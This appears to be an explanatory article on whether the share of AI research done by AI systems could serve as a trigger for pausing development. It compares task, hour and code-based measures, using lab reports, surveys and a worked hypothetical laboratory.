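# AI's share of AI research as a trigger for pausing AI development

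## Why a pause might be tied to how much AI research is done by AI

AI research is all the work of making AI systems better, from choosing questions and writing code to running experiments and judging results. A few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those systems for a growing part of the work, and several intend to have AI do all of it. That prospect has led company staff, legislators and researchers to ask for a way to slow AI development. Under some proposals, this should happen when AI does a given fraction of AI research. A pause trigger is a condition like this, agreed in advance, that obliges developers to slow or stop once it is met.

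AI's share of research can mean its share of the tasks, the hours, the money or the credit for results. These shares can differ several-fold, even in one laboratory on one day.

### The feedback loop

A model that writes good code lets a laboratory test more ideas in a month. Some of the ideas work and go into the next model, which writes better code or takes on a job that the previous model could not do, so the laboratory can test still more ideas. The idea of such a loop dates back to at least 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes his prediction in its report on an expert workshop held at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025.

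Developers use the term recursive self-improvement for the last stage of this process, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that "We are not there yet". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

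The loop can operate without making progress continually accelerate. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, AI's help may only keep progress at its old pace. Self-acceleration occurs only if better AI speeds up AI research enough for the rate of progress to keep rising (a later section gives the exact condition). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that productivity gains from AI had not reached the level needed for this by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

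Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. People will understand less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress will leave them less time to notice what a new system can do and to respond. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain the first reason in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Reviewers would have more code, experiments and decisions to check each day, while researchers who no longer do the work by hand lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. They add that automation could also have the opposite effect, because AI agents leave fuller records than people do, and researchers with less coding to do have more time for checking.

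Much of this could happen out of public view, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously inside a company while outsiders see little until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. Better test scores would reveal such a speedup only after it had begun. AI's share of the work is an attractive warning sign because it should start to rise earlier, while people still do the rest and can stop.

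AI's share of AI research could rise in several different scenarios, and the workshop's participants disagreed about which to expect. AI might automate more and more of the work and raise productivity by 20%, then tenfold, then a thousandfold. Its share might rise just as far while each unit of research effort yields less, so that capabilities level off. Some jobs might stay beyond AI and limit the pace of everything else, or people might keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues would like more data, but they doubt it will settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp can explain away contrary evidence.

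### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the argument spread beyond the specialist literature. On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. In it, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition asks for the means to slow down later, and as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it does not ask any company to slow down now. On September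 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the planned researcher could set its own research questions.

The US government was unpersuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that "we can't pause" because China would not (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios, 2026). Others doubted the companies' sincerity. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing the week before its June essay, and that in February it had dropped a pledge never to train a system without guaranteeing in advance that its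 safety measures were adequate. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa disputed the premise in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He took the growing amount of AI-written code as a sign of a helpful technology and saw no "great leap" in it.

### What a pause trigger has to do

A conditional rule has a political advantage over a demand to stop today, because people who expect no dramatic acceleration give up little by accepting a threshold they think AI will never reach, while people who fear one get a commitment. IFP, a Washington think tank, made a version of this argument in August 2026 when it proposed that "pacing" should mean setting thresholds in advance and moving resources out of the riskiest research if AI crosses them. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025), Tom Davidson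 had similarly suggested that companies watch for early warning signs and pause if they see them, unless they already have protective measures in place.

The trigger has to fire before the danger arrives. If it fires only after progress has run at five times its normal pace for six months, two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress will already have happened. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, criticises a threshold of this kind and puts the figure at roughly three years. Firing too early also has a downside, because it holds back useful systems for the sake of a danger that may be distant, and the trigger's supporters may not get a second chance at a pause.

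The trigger also has to be hard to game. A company that must stop at 80% has a strong incentive to report 79%, and could do so by splitting one automated task into several human ones, moving work to a contractor, or relabeling research as product development. Even when no one intends to evade a narrow rule, work shifts to whatever the rule doesn't cover. When OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class work in one set of training workloads fell by 59% in the following week, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop.

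Outsiders must also be able to measure the trigger. Companies release most of the relevant figures voluntarily, if at all, and they choose the definitions. For a scheme based on capability tests, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that third parties evaluate unreleased models and keep some of the tests private. A trigger based on AI's share of research would need comparable access to time records, accounts or usage logs. It would also need a definition precise enough for two auditors at the same laboratory to get the same number, and that depends on what the research consists of.

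### The stages of AI research

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* in 2026. It divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations.

Deciding means choosing which questions to pursue, which projects to continue and who gets the computing power. Designing comes next and means turning a question into an experiment and a specification. For example, researchers might ask whether a new way of filtering training data makes a model better at mathematics, and work out what comparison would show it. Building means writing the code and creating the datasets. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models,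 far more than a person could have made alone.

Then someone has to run the experiment, which for a large model means spreading it over many machines and watching for failures. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. The next step is analysis, which means working out what the results mean and whether to trust them. The last is communicating the findings to the people who decide what comes next, and then the cycle starts again.

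AI's progress through these stages is uneven, so a laboratory can automate most of the middle of the process but little of the beginning or end. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. At OpenAI, the use of coding agents grew in every category of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

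### Substitutes, complements and bottleneck tasks

How much it helps to automate part of AI research depends on whether the inputs to research are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as when an hour of coding by an AI agent can replace an hour by a person. They are complements if the process needs both. For example, ten times as much experimental code does not yield ten times the results if there are only enough chips to run a tenth of it.

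Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. At σ = 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output even when the other is abundant. If σ is above 1, the abundant input can largely replace the scarce one.

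AI can both substitute for and complement human researchers in the same laboratory. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), either people or AI can do any given task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0 and 1. AI can therefore replace the programmer, but more programming cannot substitute for deciding what to program. A bottleneck task is one that the whole process needs and that AI cannot yet speed up. Bottlenecks can also shift, as when Anthropic found that human review became the new constraint once Claude was producing much more code.

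According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the bottleneck could instead be data or the computing power needed for experiments, for training or for running the AI workers. The evidence on computing power is limited and mixed. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, between computing power and research labour. In the baseline model they are strong substitutes, so more AI labour could keep progress accelerating on the same chips. The other model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier and puts σ near zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves little without more chips.

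### The example laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory that employs 100 researchers at $1 million a year each allows the measures to be compared on equal terms. The researchers spend 50% of their time coding, 30% running and analysing experiments, and 20% choosing questions and judging results. Research always needs these three activities in that proportion, which is the strict case of σ = 0.

Now AI takes over the coding and the experiments. An AI agent works ten times as fast as a person, so it finishes a person-year of work in just over five weeks. The laboratory can run as many agents at once as it needs. A person-year of work done by AI costs $20,000, a fiftieth of a researcher's annual pay. All 100 people move to choosing questions and judging results.

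| Work | Before: person-years per year | After: equivalent person-years per year | Who does it after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 50 | 250 | AI |
| Running and analysing experiments | 30 | 150 | AI |
| Choosing questions and judging results | 20 | 100 | People |

With the old output as 1, output is whichever of these three ratios is smallest:

output = min(coding ÷ 50, experiments ÷ 30, choosing and judging ÷ 20)

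The 100 people now supply 100 person-years of choosing and judging, up from 20, so that ratio is 5. AI supplies enough of the other two kinds of work to match, and output rises fivefold. This gain depends on moving the 80 people whose work AI replaced into choosing and judging. If the laboratory had dismissed them instead, its output would have stayed at 1, at roughly a fifth of the cost. Faster agents would not raise output, because choosing and judging is the bottleneck and people do all of it.

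The set-up assumes that a good programmer is equally good at picking research questions, that AI's work needs no extra checking, and that chips for the experiments never run short. These assumptions favor AI, so a real laboratory would probably get less than a fivefold gain from the same change.

But even if every quantity were known exactly, AI's share of the research would depend on what one counts. As later sections show, it ranges from under 10% to 80% in this one laboratory, so a pause trigger set at 50% would fire under only some ways of counting.

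## Share of research tasks

Task share is the fraction of a stated list of research tasks that AI does, with a stated weight for each task. If task i has weight wᵢ, and aᵢ is the part of it that AI does, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), then

task share = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The arithmetic is easy, and the disagreements are about what goes into it. Someone has to choose the weights. They also have to decide whether aᵢ records what AI could do or what it in fact does, and whether the list stays as it was on some past date or changes with the work. In the example laboratory, AI has taken over coding and experiments, and people only choose questions and judge results. Its task share could be any of these:

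| Tasks on the list | Weights | Calculation | Task share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three activities people did before AI | All equal | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |
| The three activities people did before AI | Person-years before AI | (50 + 30) ÷ 100 | 80% |
| The one activity people do now | Any | 0 ÷ 1 | 0% |

A pause trigger set at 75% would fire only if the rule used the old list and the old hours.

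### Weighting the tasks

Counting every task equally is simple, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the laboratory lists choosing questions and judging results separately, AI does two tasks out of four, or 50%. If it instead splits coding into writing, debugging and speeding up code, AI does four out of five, or 80%. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research in terms of the share of tasks that machines can perform, and he lets a task be anything from "collecting and analysing data" to a single laboratory technique. A theory can leave the definition open, but a pause trigger needs a fixed list of tasks, because otherwise a company near the threshold could get back under it by rewriting its list.

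Weighting by hours removes this problem, since splitting a task only divides its hours among the parts. But the hours a task takes are a poor measure of its importance. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. Six emphasised that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, yet their descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging are time-consuming. A list weighted by hours would count choosing a topic as a few days' work, even though a bad choice can waste months of coding.

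In the same interviews, Owen asked participants to imagine AI that could do two jobs unaided. One was to swap a component of a language model for a more efficient version, then retrain and test the model. The other was to find a timing bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight expected AI that could do at least one of these jobs to change their work considerably, for instance by taking over half of their hours or more. Estimates varied widely, with one participant putting the first job at 60% of their time and another at "hours or days in a multi-month project". One participant warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the share of hours AI took over.

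These were rough guesses by eight people, and Owen recommended following up by measuring how researchers spend their time, for example with screen recordings. Such a study could now test the prediction, because AI has since become good at running well-specified experiments.

Weights can also reflect economic value, usually approximated by what employers pay for the work. All the researchers in the example laboratory earn the same, so weighting by value gives 80%, the same as weighting by hours. If an hour of choosing and judging were worth four hours of coding, that activity would weigh as much as the other two combined, and the task share would fall to 50%. But employers pay for whole jobs, so someone would have to estimate the value of each task.

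### What AI could do and what it does

AI may be able to do a task that a laboratory still gives to people. In Jones's model, the reason is cost: a laboratory uses AI for a task only if a dollar spent on AI buys at least as much work as a dollar spent on people. The test is a ratio:

cost advantage = (AI's output per dollar) ÷ (a person's output per dollar)

In the example laboratory, a person-year of work costs $1 million from a researcher and $20,000 from AI, a ratio of 50. If a chip shortage raised AI's price to $1.2 million, the ratio would drop to 0.83 and the laboratory would go back to human programmers. Its task share in practice would fall to zero, although AI would be as capable as before.

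Owen's interviewees described obstacles besides cost. Two said that researchers need to know their code in detail to make sense of the results, which limits what they can hand over to AI. Three suggested that chips might be too scarce to run AI workers, and that laboratories might prefer to use them for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, most forecasting methods assess how soon AI will be technically able to do a task and neglect costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work.

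Chan and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of research tasks AI could do and the share it does, with capability tests as the leading indicator and separate measures of automation in practice. A pause trigger has to specify which share it uses. The share AI could do gives earlier warning, but estimating it means guessing how well test results carry over to real projects. Actual use can be observed, but a company that has built a very capable model and barely used it would have a low share, and could raise it quickly.

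### The 20%-to-100% milestone

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined the speed of AI "takeoff" using the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. In his definition, takeoff begins when that share reaches 20% and ends when it reaches 100%. He used a list of tasks from 2020 and weighted each by its economic value that year.

"Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. This places his measure between what is technically possible and what happens in practice. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. A model that could do a programmer's work would not meet this condition if there were only enough chips to run a hundred copies.

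Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought that a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might reach 5%, and that at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He valued the 20% at about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half went to labour.

He estimated how long takeoff would last from how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to train AI for 100% of the tasks than for 20%, and how fast developers would increase it. His best guess was that it would take 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. Without help from AI, he expected developers to add about half a factor of ten a year, which gives eight years. The estimate fell to about five years when he let AI speed up research and the wider economy as it automated more tasks, and made other refinements.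 When he ran the model many times with varying assumptions, the median was about three years.

For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years. This is longer than the median for the whole economy because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier than 20% of all tasks. Davidson thought AI research might be much easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already do most of it by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy. If he was right, a trigger set at 20% of research tasks would typically leave about four years before full automation. But a tenth of the runs took less than 1.6 years and a tenth took more than 14.6, largely because the distance from 20% to full automation is unknown. Davidson considered anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible.

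He also acknowledged that the share would be hard to measure and that the economy has no fixed set of tasks.

### Frozen and redrawn lists

A frozen list records the work as it was on a chosen date. It allows comparisons between years, and a company can't lower AI's share of its work by redefining jobs after the rule takes effect. But a frozen list goes out of date. AI could do everything on a list from 2020 while thousands of people worked on research tasks that no one had thought of then. Something similar has already happened in programming, as a later section on compilers describes.

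A redrawn list follows the work as it changes. If it covers only what people currently do, each task drops off once AI takes it over, and the share can stay near zero until people have nothing left to do. The example laboratory's share is 0% on such a list, even though its output has risen fivefold. (A new list of everything the laboratory does, including AI's work, would give 67% or 80% again, because the laboratory still needs the three activities in the same proportions.)

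Real laboratories seem to be moving in this direction. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing part of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, a task that an older list would barely include. Anthropic considers a future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, which makes up less than 10% of the work, and Claude does the rest. AI's share would then be above 90% on a list of all the work, but close to zero on a list of what people mostly do.

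A trigger based only on the tasks people still do would therefore fire far too late, if at all. A trigger based on a frozen list avoids that failure but can fire when research has barely accelerated, because automating 80% of the old tasks is by itself weak evidence of how much research has sped up (see the section on Amdahl's law). A regulator could freeze the list for the threshold and separately require companies to report what new work people have taken on.

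### Epoch AI's task list

All of these calculations need a list of research tasks. The standard task list for the US economy, O\*NET, covers about 1,000 occupations, but its descriptions are too broad. Its closest match to a frontier AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

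Epoch AI published a more detailed alternative in June 2026, drawing on earlier studies and brainstorming. It divides AI research into six phases, each with its own inputs and outputs. The "run" phase, for example, might start with a benchmark and the software needed to run it, and end with a set of results. This phase has three parts: monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping the systems that serve models to users stable. Each part lists individual tasks.

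The team split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. They also went into more detail on tasks that call for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste. They considered organising the list by stages of a model's development, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

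They rated how far current AI automates each task on a six-point scale:

| Rating | What AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces |
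| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The team did not combine the ratings into a single share in the post, but they hoped an improved version could support a measure to track over time. They called the ratings quite subjective and asked AI researchers to correct them. Epoch AI says that posts in this newsletter represent only their authors' views. OpenAI has already used the list to classify what its coding agents write, but the resulting figures show only which tasks the agents work on, not how much of each task people still do.

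Better ratings would not fix the deeper problems with this measure. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply, so the average rating across all sixty might change a lot while the ratings for the important tasks did not. Some tasks might also disappear without anyone automating them. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share results in other ways. If AI made progress in a way that looked nothing like human research, a list of the tasks people do today would not capture it.

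### Partly automated tasks

In most real cases, a person specifies the task, AI does some or most of it, and the person checks the result. A task share needs a rule for counting these cases, and the rule can affect the result more than the weights do. Suppose AI's coding and experiments in the example laboratory needed supervision, so each scored 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and its occasional help with choosing and judging scored 1.

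| Rule | Task share, equal weights | Task share, old hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a 5 counts as AI's work | 0% | 0% |
| A 4 or 5 counts as AI's work | 67% | 80% |
| Each task counts as its rating divided by 5 | 60% | 68% |

The last rule assumes that each step up the scale is equally large, but the scale's definitions give no reason to think so. Measuring the human time that remains would be more meaningful. If people spent one hour specifying and checking for every ten that coding and experiments used to take, and did all the choosing and judging themselves, AI would do 90% of each automated task. Its overall share would be 72% if tasks were weighted by the hours they used to take.

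By this standard, AI could write every line of code and still have a low share. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said that people would have to check an unreliable system's work, which could take long enough to cancel out the benefit. Supervision is still common. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of those its agents completed successfully.

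Answers can be far apart even within one survey. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. On average they used it in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. The survey also mixes two of the choices described above, because the 0–20% is what people said they *could* delegate, while the 59% is what they said they did with Claude's help. Both figures are out of date because the models available then were much weaker than today's, but a survey now would face the same ambiguity.

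### Tasks that exist because AI made them cheap

Respondents to the same survey estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. This included nice-to-have dashboards, tedious documentation, and exploratory work that was not worth a person's time. If these estimates are right, about 16% of all their work was new (27% of 59%). Leaving out this new work, which replaced nobody, would lower the share done with Claude from 59% to about 51%.

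New tasks can raise AI's share even when AI has taken over none of the old ones. Suppose the 100 people in the example laboratory carried on as before, while AI did clean-up work that would have taken them another 25 person-years. AI's share would be 25 ÷ 125, or 20%, on a list redrawn to include the clean-up and weighted by human time, but zero on the frozen list.

Weighting tasks by the time a person would need probably exaggerates the importance of work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, which suggests it did not think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's salary. Weighting the fixes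 by what Anthropic would have paid for them would give a smaller number.

Leaving out new tasks would also be a mistake, because some of them contribute directly to better models. For example, a company employee used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments. A frozen list would count only as many of these as a person would have built without AI, however much the rest sped up progress.

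## Share of working hours and of code

Hours look easier to measure than tasks, because a computer can log how long an AI agent runs and nobody has to agree on a list first. Hour share is the fraction of working time that AI supplies:

hour share = AI hours ÷ (AI hours + human hours)

An AI hour can mean either an hour of an agent's running time or the amount of work a person would do in an hour. In the example laboratory, AI does 400 person-years of coding and experiments a year. Its agents work ten times as fast as people, so this work takes them 40 agent-years, if an agent-year has as many hours as a person's working year. The 100 researchers work 100 person-years in the same year.

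| What counts as an AI hour | Calculation | Hour share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An hour of agent running time | 40 ÷ (40 + 100) | 29% |
| Work that would take a person an hour ("human-equivalent time") | 400 ÷ (400 + 100) | 80% |

Both figures differ from the human time that AI saves, which is the hours people no longer spend on work they would have done without AI. The laboratory's researchers used to spend 80 person-years a year on coding and experiments and now spend none, so AI saves 80 person-years a year. The other 320 person-years of AI work replaced no human work, because the laboratory never had the staff to do it.

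Running time is an awkward measure for a pause trigger because faster agents would move the laboratory further from the threshold. If the agents became twice as fast, they would do the same work in 20 agent-years, and AI's share would fall from 29% to 17%.

Both shares can also be the same whether or not research has sped up. Suppose the laboratory had dismissed 80 people and kept its output at the old level. AI would then do 80 person-years of work in 8 agent-years, alongside 20 people, and its share would still be 80% by human-equivalent time and 29% by running time.

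### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI reported its agents' running time in its September 2026 account of its own research. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents supplied 76% of the total (3.1 ÷ 4.1). A workday here is eight hours. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that agents therefore ran for 24.8 hours per human workday, roughly what a single agent would supply by running day and night. If OpenAI had counted agent time in 24-hour days and human time in eight-hour workdays, the agents' share would have been 51%.

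The data cover most of OpenAI's agent use. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and the people who build infrastructure. When it counts how many agents someone runs at once, it includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Jungco takes the 3.1 figure to include them too, though OpenAI's wording doesn't make this clear.

Running time doesn't measure output, because an hour of it might contain a great deal of useful work or very little. Kahn (2026) treated the two as the same in the opening of *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, which said that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its researchers work. That figure counts running time. If OpenAI's agents were ten times as fast as people, like those in the example laboratory, 3.1 agent-workdays would hold 31 days of human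 work, and AI's share by human-equivalent time would be 97%. If they did useful work at half a person's pace, because they often went wrong and started again, the share would be 61%.

At OpenAI, agents' share of the combined hours worked by agents and people was below 50% before June and reached 76% by the middle of August. Among research staff who used OpenAI's tools, the median amount of text that AI generated for them was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

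The rise was also uneven. In OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily use, measured by its price, stays near zero in February, climbs slowly until June, levels off and then rises sharply from late July. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access at that point to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, a single new model can take a laboratory past a threshold within weeks, and a regulator who checked the figure once a year would miss it.

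A few heavy users probably account for much of the total. By June, the top 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran several agents at once, for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. By August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than ten times as much agent work, measured by price, as the median researcher. The typical researcher therefore probably had well under 3.1 agent-workdays of help.

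OpenAI sorted its agents' writing by Epoch AI's task list and measured it in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and produce. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased notably. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where several teams help researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

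Planning makes up a very small share of the writing, but that share is hard to interpret, because a decision to drop a project might take one sentence while the project's code might take thousands of lines.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and sorted the requests by how long a person would have needed. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. People stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, though an intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a change of plan.

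Supervising AI can slow research considerably while barely changing AI's share of working hours. Suppose researchers in the example laboratory spent one hour specifying and checking for every ten hours' worth of human work that AI did. The old level of output would then need 20 person-years of choosing and judging plus 8 of supervision, so 100 people could produce 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6, times that output instead of five times. AI's share by human-equivalent time would fall only from 80% to 74%.

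OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks, including computing power. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking the number in January 2025, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown significantly, so agents don't explain the whole increase. OpenAI still considers the data consistent with its staff's impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

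### Estimating how long a person would have taken

Human-equivalent time is closer to what most people would understand by AI's share of the work, but it has to be estimated, because logs don't record how long a person would have needed. When there are thousands of tasks, another AI model is likely to make the estimates. OpenAI used a model to estimate task lengths in its June report and called the results directional rather than exact.

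METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the method on its own staff. It took 5,305 records of work that seven technical employees had done in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. METR compared this with the time the employees had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message:

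time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

The factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across employees. Taken at face value, this means that AI saved one employee a third of the time these tasks would have taken and saved another 92%, in the same month at the same organisation.

METR believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The records cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. The model also compared employees with a generic engineer, although people who specialise in a task are faster at it. Several employees estimated their own savings, and all of their estimates were lower than the method's.

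METR had only 34 human estimates to check the model against. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too long. If the true figure for the example laboratory's AI were 200 person-years instead of 400, the AI's share would be 67%. If it were 800, the share would be 89%. An auditor acting in good faith could therefore find the laboratory above or below any pause threshold between 67% and 89%.

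Even accurately measured shares also rise more slowly as they approach 100%. If agent use at OpenAI doubled from 3.1 to 6.2 agent-workdays per human workday, AI's share of running time would rise only from 76% to 86%. Another doubling would take it to 93%. A rule could avoid this by setting its threshold on the ratio of AI hours to human hours, which has no upper limit.

### Code as a measure of output

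Code is an output of the work, so counting it avoids having to define an hour of AI work. It is also easy to count, because software companies record every change they merge into their shared codebase.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The figure had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the comparison period as 2021–2025 instead, which includes the year when the rise began.)

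At most about an eighth of this code replaces lines that an engineer would have typed in 2024, and the rest is extra. So the 80% figure does not mean that Claude took over 80% of what engineers used to do.

Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. It adds that employees have no reason to pad their code, because it doesn't reward them for the number of lines they write. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model, Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold.

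Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026. A line of Claude's code counted in one year may therefore be worth more than a line counted the year before.

The share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code that never go into the main codebase. The company's lower figure of 80% covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

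Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true" at Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not all. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged code on average. Redwood Research thought the share would be closer to 90% if one counted every useful script, including those run once and thrown away. A trigger set at 75% of code would therefore have fired if it counted all of those scripts, but not if it counted only merged code. Redwood Research also guessed that engineers who had AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

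Google announced on April 22, 2026, that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The figure covers all of Google, where most engineers work on products such as search and maps, so it is weak evidence of AI's share of AI research. It also includes code that people closely directed. Google DeepMind reported in October that autonomous agents had made only about 12% of its code changes.

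Other figures are worded differently. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's models were "authoring or co-authoring" a share of its code similar to Anthropic's. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals said that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025 (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares the two). If an engineer writes a function and lets AI finish the last few lines, that code would count toward some of these figures but not others.

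By October 2026 Google no longer found this number useful. When an interviewer asked chief executive Sundar Pichai for an update, he called it "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Google instead follows newer measures, including rollbacks, which are changes that engineers have to undo. Pichai said rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks after the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Rollbacks are a better measure of quality, but a pause trigger based on the share of code written by AI would now depend on a number that one of the leading developers no longer considers worth updating.

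### How the counts become inflated

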